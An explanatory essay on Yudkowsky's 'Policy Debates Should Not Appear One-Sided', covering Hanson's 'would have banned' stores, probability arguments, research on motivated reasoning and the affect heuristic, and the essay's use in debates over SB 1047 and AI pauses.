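# Yudkowsky's "Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided" and its use in debates over AI regulation

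## What the post argues, and why facts and policies differ

*Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. He posted it on 3 March 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed, and it later became part of the Sequences, the essays around which the online forum LessWrong grew up. Yudkowsky argues that the evidence on a question of fact should fall mostly on one side, while a policy with many consequences will normally have real benefits and real drawbacks. A one-sided debate, in which every consideration appears to favour the same answer, is therefore natural when people argue about what is true but suspicious when they argue about what to do. The essay discusses drugs, quack remedies and the shops that might sell them, and people have since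 used it in arguments over AI regulation.

### The dispute over banned products

The essay came out of an argument about paternalism, meaning policy that limits people's choices for their own benefit. In *Paternalism Is About Bias* (2007), written the week before a public debate on the subject at George Mason University, Hanson pointed out that a government that thinks a drug or a doctor is unsafe can usually just say so. He proposed "would have banned" stores, which could sell anything regulators would have outlawed to customers who passed a test showing that they understood the regulators' disapproval. He thought we have no such stores because people would shop there, since citizens do not always believe regulators. In his view, regulators who ban instead of warning must believe that citizens are biased against their advice. Hanson wrote that paternalism is just arrogance unless it rests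 on evidence stronger than either group's confidence in itself, because each group will underestimate its own bias.

Hanson, who proposed the stores, had held the idea for a decade. Hanson (1996), in *The "Would Have Banned" Label*, imagined a law that let regulators stamp a product with a skull and crossbones, a dead cat or a big "BAD", but not forbid it. A rational consumer who trusted the regulator would avoid the product, as under a ban, and one who did not could ignore the stamp. Hanson (2003), in *Warning labels as cheap-talk*, complicated this argument by treating a label as a message that costs its sender nothing. Any small market failure tempts regulators to lie about quality, and consumers, suspecting this, do not fully believe the label. A warning can therefore carry less information than a ban. The economist Bryan Caplan described the consumer's reasoning in *Robin, Radon, and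 Regulation*: if even safety-obsessed regulators leave the choice to me, how bad can it be? He reasoned that way about a radon vent for his new house, went without one, and later learned that radon is among the most dangerous indoor pollutants.

In the essay, Yudkowsky recalls replying that there were excellent arguments for Hanson's proposal, but that "some poor, honest, not overwhelmingly educated mother of five children" would still walk in, buy Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink for her arthritis, and die. Readers took this as a case for regulation, which puzzled him, because he thought he had only stated a fact. *Some wisdom on paternalism* (2007), a blog entry dated the same day as the essay, quotes the comment he originally left under Hanson's post, which was in one respect more even-handed than his retelling. He wrote that people would get hurt through no fault but having been born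 stupid, and also that the stores would bring social benefits, such as important medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration would take another five years to approve. The blogger, who was sceptical of regulation, enjoyed the comment as a point against it, while other readers thought Yudkowsky was arguing for it.

Under the essay, a commenter named Hal defended the readers who had guessed wrong. He said that most people mention only the facts that help them, so an audience can reasonably infer a speaker's side from the facts the speaker raises. He suspected that Yudkowsky did favour regulation. Yudkowsky replied that he did not favour it in this context, "nor would I say that I really oppose it", and that his concern was with the rationality of the disputants. Hal's point about audiences still holds. A foreseeable death is a reason for a ban, so mentioning one does support that side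 of the debate. The readers' mistake was to treat that one reason as settling the question.

Another commenter called the death speculation rather than fact, arguing that nobody could profit from selling poison while the victims' families could sue. A reply pointed out that some people have made a lot of money from fake cures, some of which were poisonous. Hanson's entrance test would presumably turn a few customers away too. But Yudkowsky's point holds if even one person would pass the test, disbelieve the warning and die, and that is hard to doubt with enough stores.

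### The argument

A question of fact has one answer, and that answer has observable effects. Yudkowsky's example is whether life on Earth arose by natural selection (he later explained that he meant life's development, not its origin). If it did, the same process accounts for the fossils of extinct animals, the fit between species and their surroundings, and much else. These pieces of evidence are correlated because they share a cause, so anyone who examines them will keep reaching the same answer. On the Bayesian account, an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so strong evidence seldom favors the wrong side.

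Nothing comparable makes the consequences of a policy all good or all bad. Stefan Schubert's *Multiple Factor Explanations Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2014) spelled out the reason, which Yudkowsky had left implicit. Natural selection causes the evidence for natural selection, but even if lower taxes are the right policy, their rightness does not cause the arguments for them. A tax cut has one effect on household budgets and another on public services, and there is no general reason why both should be good or both bad. When someone reports that every effect of a favoured policy is good, the more likely explanation is the way they assessed the effects, which Yudkowsky attributed to partisan and wishful thinking.

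In LessWrong's reference entry of the same title, Davis, Nesov and PeerInfinity write that "almost any course of action has both costs and benefits". According to the *SEQ RERUN* notice that reintroduced the post to readers in 2011, policy questions should "only rarely" look one-sided to an objective observer. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim, which his argument supports, that there is "no reason" for complex actions to be one-sided. The argument makes a one-sided policy debate improbable but still possible, and how improbable depends on the policy.

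Yudkowsky added two safeguards that people who quote only the title tend to miss. First, a policy can have both costs and benefits and still be lopsided, with one far outweighing the other. He noted that if policies never tilted one way or the other, nobody could decide anything. Second, he warned against thinking it wise to compromise "with perfect evenness" between whichever two positions get the most airtime. This is false balance, the treatment of two positions as equally strong because both are prominent. Concluding from the essay that the truth about a policy must lie halfway between its loudest supporters and opponents contradicts this warning.

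Yudkowsky instead wanted an open cost-benefit analysis that lists a policy's good and bad consequences, weighs each by its size and probability, and compares the totals. A supporter of the stores should be able to say that the mother's death would be horrible, that she did not deserve it, and that the stores should stay open anyway because their benefits outweigh their harms. One commenter said much the same about motorcycles, which he opposed banning even though they kill thousands of people a year. Yudkowsky could not imagine a politician talking like this, but another commenter cited a 1996 television interview with Madeleine Albright. Asked about a claim that half a million Iraqi children had died under American sanctions, she answered that "the price is worth it". She was heavily criticised and later expressed regret, which rather supports Yudkowsky's doubt.

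The essay also gives a figure for the genetic component of intelligence. Commenters immediately contested the figure, but the argument does not depend on it.

### Eight observations and eight effects

Evidence about a true hypothesis can be much more likely to fall on one side than the effects of a policy, as some hypothetical numbers illustrate. If a hypothesis is true and each of eight independent observations has a 90% chance of supporting it, all eight will support it 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and at least seven will 81% of the time. If a policy has eight effects, each with an independent 50% chance of being good, all eight will be good about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸, or one policy in 256).

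Even when a hypothesis is true, all the evidence supports it in fewer than half of cases. Because a little contrary evidence is normal, the essay's claim about facts is better stated as saying that the evidence should be mostly one-sided.

The observations are independent only for someone who already knows that the hypothesis is true. For someone who doesn't know, each observation changes the probability of the next. Suppose that person starts at even odds, and that a favourable observation occurs nine times in ten if the hypothesis is true and one time in ten if it is false. One favourable observation then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the next observation will be favourable from 0.5 to 0.82. By contrast, learning that a policy has one good effect leaves the probability that its next effect is good at 0.5.

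A LessWrong essay from March 2022 illustrates this contrast with causal diagrams. In the diagram for evolution, arrows run from the theory to its traces: fossils, a genetic code common to all life, and the resemblance between embryos of different species. Probability flows both ways along these arrows, since each trace supports the theory and a well-supported theory makes further traces more likely. The diagram for a policy looks similar, with arrows from legalising marijuana to its consequences. Legalisation would mean fewer arrests, lower costs for police and prisons, fewer criminal records and new tax revenue. It would also increase use, which would mean more people enjoying the drug, more cases of lowered IQ or schizophrenia, and more deaths caused by stoned drivers. Probability flows along these arrows too, but value does not, so finding that legalisation saves money on prisons is no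 evidence that it makes the roads safer.

Five of those effects are good and two are bad, but the count is a poor guide. In the analysis the essay draws on, by the blogger Scott Alexander, the effect on road deaths most likely dominates the total. The essay's author suspects, but admits having no formal evidence, that one or two effects outweigh all the rest in most cost-benefit analyses, because there is no reason for effects to be equal in size. If so, most policies have both benefits and harms, but one side far outweighs the other, and a long list of benefits is not a good reason to support a policy until someone has measured the largest effects, good or bad.

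### Objections to the premises

Commenters on LessWrong argued that most conceivable policies, such as settling all future policy by consulting a sack of potatoes, are hopeless and people don't bother to discuss them, so the policies we see debated are a selected sample. Suppose that selection is strong, so that each of the eight effects of a debated policy has a probability of 0.8 of being good. The probability that all eight are good then rises from 0.4% to 17%, which should make anyone slower to allege bias when someone lists only benefits. But five in six such policies still have at least one bad effect, and the probability for each effect would have to reach about 0.92 before most debated policies had only good effects. Lopsided policies do become common, since at 0.8 half of the policies have at least seven good effects. Selection can also remove policies with no visible drawbacks,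 because they often pass without much argument.

People also design policies, and they can make a policy's effects point the same way, as natural selection does with fossils. A commenter on the causal-diagram essay noted that agents pick interventions that work together towards a result, so otherwise unrelated things come to line up. Hanson's scheme is an example. Its entrance test deals with customers who misunderstand the store, and in 1996 he suggested extra legal liability when a product stamped "BAD" was involved in an injury. After readers objected that paternalism protects the very stupid, he asked whether they would accept the stores with a minimum IQ for entry. Each of these ideas answers a harm that somebody had pointed out, but each also has a drawback, most obviously for the people whom an IQ rule would keep from a medicine they need. Design makes good effects more likely but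 does not remove all the bad ones, and it can only address harms that someone has been willing to name. In the exchange about the potatoes, one participant argued for raising objections even to a policy that is clearly better than the alternative, because a slight change might meet the objection and keep the policy's advantages.

The assumption that the effects are independent is weaker. In the marijuana case, fewer arrests lead directly to cheaper prisons and fewer criminal records, so three of the benefits are close to being one. If eight effects collapse into three independent groups, the chance that all are good is 12.5%, not 0.4%. A single disputed fact can make a one-sided result even more likely. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of heaven. People who believe that certain conduct leads there see any policy that discourages it as a tragedy, while people who do not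 believe in heaven see no such loss. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of eight effects has a 95% chance of being good if some fact holds and a 5% chance if it does not, and that the fact is equally likely to be true or false. Each effect alone still has an even chance of being good, but all eight will be good about a third of the time and all eight bad about another third.

This objection limits the essay most, because the people in such a debate need not be biased. Each side may be correctly reporting what follows from its own view of the fact. Yudkowsky's distinction still helps them. They can legitimately look for one-sided evidence on the disputed fact, and they would do better to argue about that than to trade lists of consequences. But the fact usually doesn't settle everything. A believer in heaven can admit that a law promoting piety has drawbacks, since it costs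 money and curbs freedom, and still see the case for it as lopsided because salvation outweighs both.

The store example has a different weakness because the person who takes the risk is also the person who dies. One commenter imagined a driver who buys homoeopathic brake pads there and runs over a pedestrian, who never consented to the risk. Another pointed out that Hanson's own list of paternalistic bans included risky buildings, which can fall on other people. Hanson had dealt with this in 1996 by limiting his imagined law to products whose use did not substantially harm third parties, but the 2007 post does not repeat this limit. In Yudkowsky's argument, harm to the pedestrian is one more drawback that a supporter of the stores would have to admit. But harm to third parties can decide whether a particular policy is justified, since most of Hanson's case for the stores rests on leaving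 buyers to judge their own risks.

### Explanations with many causes

Schubert then extended the argument from policies to explanations. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond lists eight factors to explain why farming began in the Fertile Crescent, and all eight favoured the region. Schubert thought this suspicious, like a policy with no drawbacks, because the region should have had some disadvantages too. The causal-diagram essay replies that a list of what helped can be accurate without being complete, and that once we know an outcome occurred, we should expect its causes to mostly favour it. Its author doubts Diamond's list on other grounds. Eight independent causes of equal weight can each have a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the outcome, so either the factors overlap, or most of them are weak and one or two had most of the effect.

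## Why people deny the costs of policies they favour

Someone who sees only good effects in a favoured policy has usually overlooked a drawback. *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* describes two ways this happens. People faced with an unfair outcome, such as the mother's death in the store example, can change their view of the facts and deny that it will happen, or change their morality and deny that it is unfair. Both sides of the argument over banned products can do this. Some libertarians might say that a customer who ignores a clear warning deserves the result. Some supporters of regulation argue that regulators can learn to choose rationally and in consumers' interests. If either claim were true, that side's policy would have no drawbacks.

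### Loyalty, liking and blame

Yudkowsky attributed much of this denial to loyalty. "Arguments are soldiers," he wrote, meaning that people who have picked a side feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like betrayal. They therefore treat a drawback of their own policy as an argument for the other side, and the obvious way to attack it is to deny that the drawback exists. One commenter described meeting a supporter of legalising all drugs who would not admit that criminalising something reduces how often people do it. Another replied that the person may only have meant that drug laws have failed to reduce drug use, which is a defensible claim.

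The affect heuristic means judging a thing's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it. It can lead people to deny a policy's costs even when there is no opposing side. Someone who likes the idea of the stores for banned products will tend to think them both more useful and less deadly than someone who dislikes it, and so can lose sight of the cost by misjudging the facts.

Just-world belief is the assumption that people generally get what they deserve, and it applies only when there is a victim. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto recount in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that the psychologist Melvin Lerner was struck by how readily people blame the victims of misfortune, and traced this to a desire to live in a just world. Yudkowsky listed just-world belief as a way of changing the facts, since people may make a story seem fair by assuming, for instance, that the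 woman who dies in his example was reckless. But people who assume this can easily go on to say that she deserved to die, which changes the moral judgement too. One commenter thought this was a caricature of libertarians, and was told in reply that "everyone gets what they deserve" was the sincere motto of a wealthy family friend in Brazil. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that stupidity is not malice, and that a fair universe would not punish sloppy thinking with death.

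Psychologists would call much of this motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and separated the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with the second goal search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and sometimes combine these into new theories. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well academically may recall more successes than failures, and may think of reasons why their personality suits academic work. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know.

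Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a dispassionate observer, and that strong contrary arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. A supporter of the stores who wants to believe that nobody will die there needs an argument, such as that lawsuits will deter anyone from selling poison. If Kunda is right, people should find it easiest to deny the costs of untried policies, because there is little evidence to contradict a convenient forecast.

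She also reported an objection from the 1970s, when critics pointed out that researchers could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive, because the favoured conclusion may have seemed more plausible given what the person already believed. The same objection applies to policy debates. A person who has good reasons to trust markets will expect the stores to do little harm, whether or not they want that to be true. Only experiments that change the feeling or the moral view without changing the relevant evidence can rule out this explanation.

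### Judging risks by liking

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reported two such experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Studies had often found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. If this link comes from a quick overall feeling, it should become stronger when people have no time to analyse. The researchers asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. About half could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds per rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

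For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between participants' ratings of its risk and its benefit. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The evidence was weaker when the researchers correlated each person's ratings across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, the two extreme cases. The average was then −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

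The second experiment is more relevant to policy arguments. A little over 200 students in Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219) rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each one, and rated it again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the correlation between changes in risk ratings and changes in benefit ratings was −0.75.

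That figure describes group averages, and individuals were much less predictable. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the 657 attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%. So people who learned good news about a technology's benefits were more likely to lower their estimate of its risk than to raise it, but most did not lower it.

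Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, after registering their plans in advance. The correlations were −0.87 and −0.84. Texts about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale, and texts about high risks lowered perceived benefit by 1.01 points. Texts about low risks raised perceived benefit by 0.74 points, but texts about low benefits did not make the technologies seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues mention a 2019 study that did not find the inverse relationship.

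An advocate can therefore make a technology seem safer just by praising what it does, without saying anything false about its safety. But neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Finucane and colleagues accepted that people might be reasoning about net benefit, whichever scale they are asked to use. Efendic and colleagues suggested that some people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

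An inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit can also be accurate. People correctly rate vaccines as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes as the reverse. Some features of a technology also affect both its risks and its benefits. For example, a reactor that keeps breaking down is dangerous and is a poor source of electricity. Finucane and colleagues expected risk and benefit to be positively related in the world, since societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless, but they did not measure actual risks. Their experiments are better evidence that ratings of risk respond to irrelevant things, such as time pressure, than that any particular rating is wrong.

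### When moral views change factual ones

Many contested policies raise moral questions that natural gas does not. In experiments published in 2013, the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto asked whether moral views shape beliefs about what a policy will do. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* describes their first study, a survey of 1,567 visitors to a website about moral psychology. It covered capital punishment, forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and teaching school students about condoms. Participants rated how wrong each practice would be even if it worked, then estimated its costs and benefits. The more strongly people thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were, and the more they thought promoting them encouraged teenagers to have sex. The other three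 issues showed the same pattern.

A survey cannot show whether people's moral or factual beliefs came first, and people may call a practice wrong because they think it does harm, however the question is worded. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, which Liu and colleagues summarise. Participants gave their views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay that called it inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays argued from principle and did not mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. After reading the essay against capital punishment, participants thought it more immoral, less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the opposite essay changed their moral and factual beliefs in the other direction.

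This is close to a direct demonstration of Yudkowsky's complaint, since the participants changed their estimates of costs without learning anything new about them. But an essay on why executions are wrong may remind readers of miscarriages of justice they already knew about, and updating on a forgotten fact is not irrational. This explanation is hard to separate from motivated reasoning, because Kunda would say that motivated reasoning works through a one-sided search of memory.

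In a more recent preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans, Barron, Becker and Huck (*Motivated Political Reasoning*, 2022) also found that moral values influence factual beliefs through people's existing political leanings. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so. This is some evidence against the idea that people believe whatever suits them, though an online experiment can hardly reproduce the position of someone whose career depends on a policy. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, 2026) explain moral disagreement by different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm, which suggests that factual beliefs can also influence moral views.

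People also bend their moral principles. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, describe a 2009 study in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man for members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a black man for members of the New York Philharmonic, and they appealed to the rule against killing only when the man was black. Conservatives were more even-handed. But in a companion study, conservatives judged unintended civilian deaths more leniently when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did, while liberals judged both alike. Each group applied a principle selectively, which is a subtler version of deciding that the woman in the shop deserved to die.

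Yudkowsky wrote that he was raised to believe that denying reality is morally wrong, but many people have a different rule. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence does not support, as when loyalty seems to require believing that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. If people think this way about policy too, they may not take it as a criticism when told that their moral commitments have shaped their beliefs.

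There is less evidence about attitudes to AI. Liu and Moore (2025; a different Liu) found that people's judgements of an AI depend partly on whether it agrees with their moral beliefs and partly on their general attitude to AI. They studied whether AI could mediate in moral disputes, not opinions about AI policy. Still, their result is what one would expect if people who like AI, or who find that it agrees with them, judge it more favourably in every respect.

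### Omission, error and the dispute over SB 1047

People can leave out a cost without having deceived themselves. Audiences infer a speaker's side from the facts raised, as Hal said in defence of Yudkowsky's readers. Another commenter observed that people often argue by innuendo, stating facts that point to a conclusion and leaving the audience to draw it. An advocate who knows this has a reason not to mention a cost, even while privately giving it full weight, and to an observer this strategy can look the same as bias.

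The argument over SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, shows how hard it is to tell them apart. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to modify by further training. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, checks four claims by opponents against the text:

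- Some said developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. The bill then asked for "reasonable assurance", and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.
- The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false.
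- The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that a required "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies they have released. An amendment in June had limited the requirement for copies and modified versions to those under the developer's control, but another clause still seemed to cover every large model.
- Several critics said the bill would burden start-ups and academics, few of whom could spend enough to fall under it.

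Brookings judged the kill-switch claim ambiguous, and if Li was wrong, it could have been an honest mistake. The jail claim is harder to justify from the text, but it exaggerated a real cost. The bill attached a penalty of perjury to safety documents, and some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse it.

The commentary lists no misstatements by supporters, but there was probably at least one. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported in July that Wiener called the bill "light touch" and wrote that the state's attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety and "a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the attorney general could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, until the final amendment removed that power. If Brookings is right, Wiener denied a real cost to developers. Goldman also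 quoted Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers sometimes train very large models too. Supporters who described the bill as a rule for the richest companies left those groups out. One supporter, commenting on a blog post about the bill, called it "a complete no-brainer" and said that requests for the best opposing arguments had produced almost nothing but falsehoods. Another reader replied that the bill would plainly raise the cost of training.

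Neither Brookings nor Goldman mentions Yudkowsky's essay, but his test applies to the dispute they describe. People on both sides fail it, though the test does not show why. Y Combinator and Wiener each had a stake in the outcome, and each statement could be a misreading, a sincere belief shaped by that stake, or a calculated simplification. Telling which would require knowing what the speakers said in private, or whether they dropped a claim after being corrected. Exaggeration may also have worked. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and Brookings thought the misrepresentation had probably contributed to that change. They also replaced the penalty of perjury with civil liability. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

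### Whether candour loses arguments

Hal raised a problem for anyone who wants to follow Yudkowsky's advice in public. The audience gets a balanced picture if both sides admit the costs of their own policies, but if only one side does, the audience hears about that side's costs from both sides and hardly hears about the other's. On this view, candour puts a side at a disadvantage when its opponents aren't candid too, so whether people should practise it depends on the ground rules of the debate.

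Research on persuasion partly supports him. A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe compared one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing ones. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive on average than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, those that mentioned the opposing arguments without answering them were slightly less persuasive. The results of Efendic and colleagues suggest a possible reason. When people hear that something is risky, they also think less of its benefits, and when they hear that its risks are low, they think more of them. An advocate who raises a risk without answering it may therefore make a policy seem both riskier and less beneficial, while answering it may have the opposite effect.

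Raising an objection and answering it helps an advocate when the objection is false or exaggerated. A supporter of SB 1047 could bring up the fear of jail and answer it with the definition of perjury. But nobody can honestly refute a real cost. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open-source release harder if a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, and a supporter could say only that the added safety was worth it. Yudkowsky's model defence of stores that would sell banned products also accepts the cost and argues that the benefits outweigh it. Audiences may think this doesn't answer the objection. One commenter who had argued for drug legalisation this way in a class of about forty recalled that one person responded well and that everyone else, including those who favoured legalisation, seemed to ignore the argument.

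Yudkowsky did not expect politicians to admit such costs. He hoped that economists could at least acknowledge them privately, and perhaps publish them in language too obscure for the media to quote. Hal's objection does not apply to this more modest advice, because an advocate can leave a cost out of a speech and still count it when deciding what to support. But someone who spends years not mentioning a cost may stop believing in it. Liu and colleagues recall classic experiments in which people's behaviour changed their attitudes.

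Kunda reviewed studies in which people relied less on first impressions and stereotypes when they expected to justify their judgements to others. This worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence, and in some studies the incentive to be accurate made no difference or made judgements worse. The studies did not test beliefs about policy, but they suggest that writing down a policy's costs before starting to argue for it may help.

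## The post in arguments over AI regulation and pauses

The clearest use of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay in a debate about AI policy is *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which a writer using the name 1a3orn posted on LessWrong in July 2023. 1a3orn directed the essay's argument at people who share Yudkowsky's fear of AI, writing that AI policy debates "should not appear one-sided". According to 1a3orn, people who propose a policy without looking for its downsides, or who treat anyone who raises them as an opponent, are probably doing "something closer to propaganda than actual policy work".

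### Stories about regulation going wrong

1a3orn made the case through short stories about a fictional American regulator. In the first, Alice works on safety at an AI company and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks missed. Her manager orders her to fix the model's slightly worse recognition of people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads instead, because the regulator will not approve the model until she does. Congress passed the rules before anyone invented the technology that worries her.

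In the second story, a small group wants to study the inner workings of AI models, which is harmless but takes a lot of computing power. The regulator keeps refusing permission, while large AI companies and defence contractors get theirs by filling in a form. One character explains that the coalition behind the regulator had incompatible goals, so nobody should expect the regulator to pursue safety just because it was created for that purpose. 1a3orn compares this to American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable projects.

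In the third story, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues in China. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but its developers are in countries that care less about safety. The safety research that Americans did on weak systems during the ban is nearly useless. 1a3orn did not think this exact story likely, but thought something like it could happen if fear drove policy.

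The essay barely discusses what regulation might achieve, so it may not meet its own standard. One commenter noted that the first two problems probably exist in aircraft manufacturing too, yet regulation still makes flying safer. 1a3orn replied that people broadly agree about what makes an aircraft safe but disagree wildly about AI, so a law might lock in the views of whichever faction won. LessWrong readers had seen many stories about AI going wrong and hardly any about AI policy going wrong, and 1a3orn meant the essay to correct that imbalance, not to be a full assessment.

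That is a reasonable defence of one contribution to a debate where others had already described the benefits. But a list of costs cannot show that regulation would increase the risk of extinction overall, and these costs cannot simply be added up because, as 1a3orn acknowledged, some of the stories exclude each other. The big companies keep their computing power in the second story and lose it in the third, so a single law could hardly cause both.

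A downside of regulation also has to be judged against what would happen without it. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another LessWrong post from about that time, predicted that companies would pass off dangerous new models as small updates to avoid recertification, and cited the Boeing 737 MAX. A commenter asked whether the post had mentioned any downside compared with having no regulation. If the companies would have released the same models anyway, their evasion makes the rule useless but not harmful. Other readers thought that even clumsy rules would slow dangerous work.

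### Conceding a cost and weighing it

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argued that governments neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, and that they have strong reasons to race for military AI. He gave the example of nuclear technology, where governments held back civilian power but built bombs. He granted that companies' incentives are also far from perfect, but wanted a reason to believe that governments could reliably improve them. One reader asked whether the alternative was to entrust human survival to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a firm's value today reflects its expected future earnings, which is why a retiring farmer doesn't ruin the soil before selling the farm.

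The post frustrated Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. He replied that supporters of regulation, and certainly Yudkowsky, know that it often misfires, but want it because they think a world without it is "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that supporters had thought much about how companies might capture the regulator, since he had seen little writing on the subject. He also feared that rules strict enough to satisfy the most pessimistic could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. The commenter Orpheus16 said that nearly all the policy people he regularly talked to could name such dangers. Ngo did not dispute this, but said he had meant papers, talks or blog posts, "basically anything more than cursory brainstorming".

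Neither Tabarrok's post nor Kokotajlo's reply cites the 2007 essay, but its test helps to distinguish admitting a drawback from weighing it, which the exchange conflates. Someone who says that regulation often goes wrong is admitting a drawback. To weigh it, they would have to estimate it for a particular proposal and be prepared to choose differently as a result. A general concession doesn't affect anyone's choice, because it applies equally to every rule.

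Kokotajlo went further in later comments. He thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and said this had made him seriously question whether his work was helping. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build a very powerful AI in secret, but he did not want more regulation in general. He also saw some appeal in an AI pause because a simple halt is harder for companies to capture than a complicated set of rules, although he did not expect a pause to happen. The risk of capture affected which policies he preferred, though he did not quantify it. Ngo's complaint still applies to supporters who can name this risk but have never compared proposals by how well they would resist it.

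### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an AI pause would make catastrophe more likely. She thought alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, advances when researchers try methods on real systems and correct what goes wrong. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while computer chips kept improving. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows sixteenfold in ten years. Companies could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. She also expected development to move to illegal labs and to countries outside the pause, where people would take less care.

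She also opposed a worldwide pause. She put the chance of lasting tyranny at 30–40% if governments managed to enforce one. She thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment was only 1–2%.

David Manheim, who took part in the same online debate, called this an attack on a straw man. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and to negotiate a lasting international system that would allow only AI shown to be safe, not a fixed-term pause in a few countries after which every limit would be lifted. He pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked without producing a world dictatorship, and that the world had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals even though industry depended on them. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not make a global agreement follow, and that campaigners should defend the pause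 that governments are likely to adopt, not the ideal one. Similarly, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog, an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral American pause that the supporter has not proposed.

Belrose's case looks suspicious by Yudkowsky's test, because she argues that a pause would turn out badly whether it failed or succeeded. She did concede that some good safety research would get done during a pause. But several of her conclusions depend on one disputed belief, that alignment is going well, and someone who holds that belief can sincerely find little to like in a pause. Manheim thought afterward that the participants differed mostly in their predictions rather than their values.

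### The price of a year's delay

Even a pause that worked perfectly would have a downside if advanced AI could cure diseases. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose advanced AI would end all such deaths, unless it killed everyone. A year's delay would then result in 60 million more deaths, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people alive today, on average.

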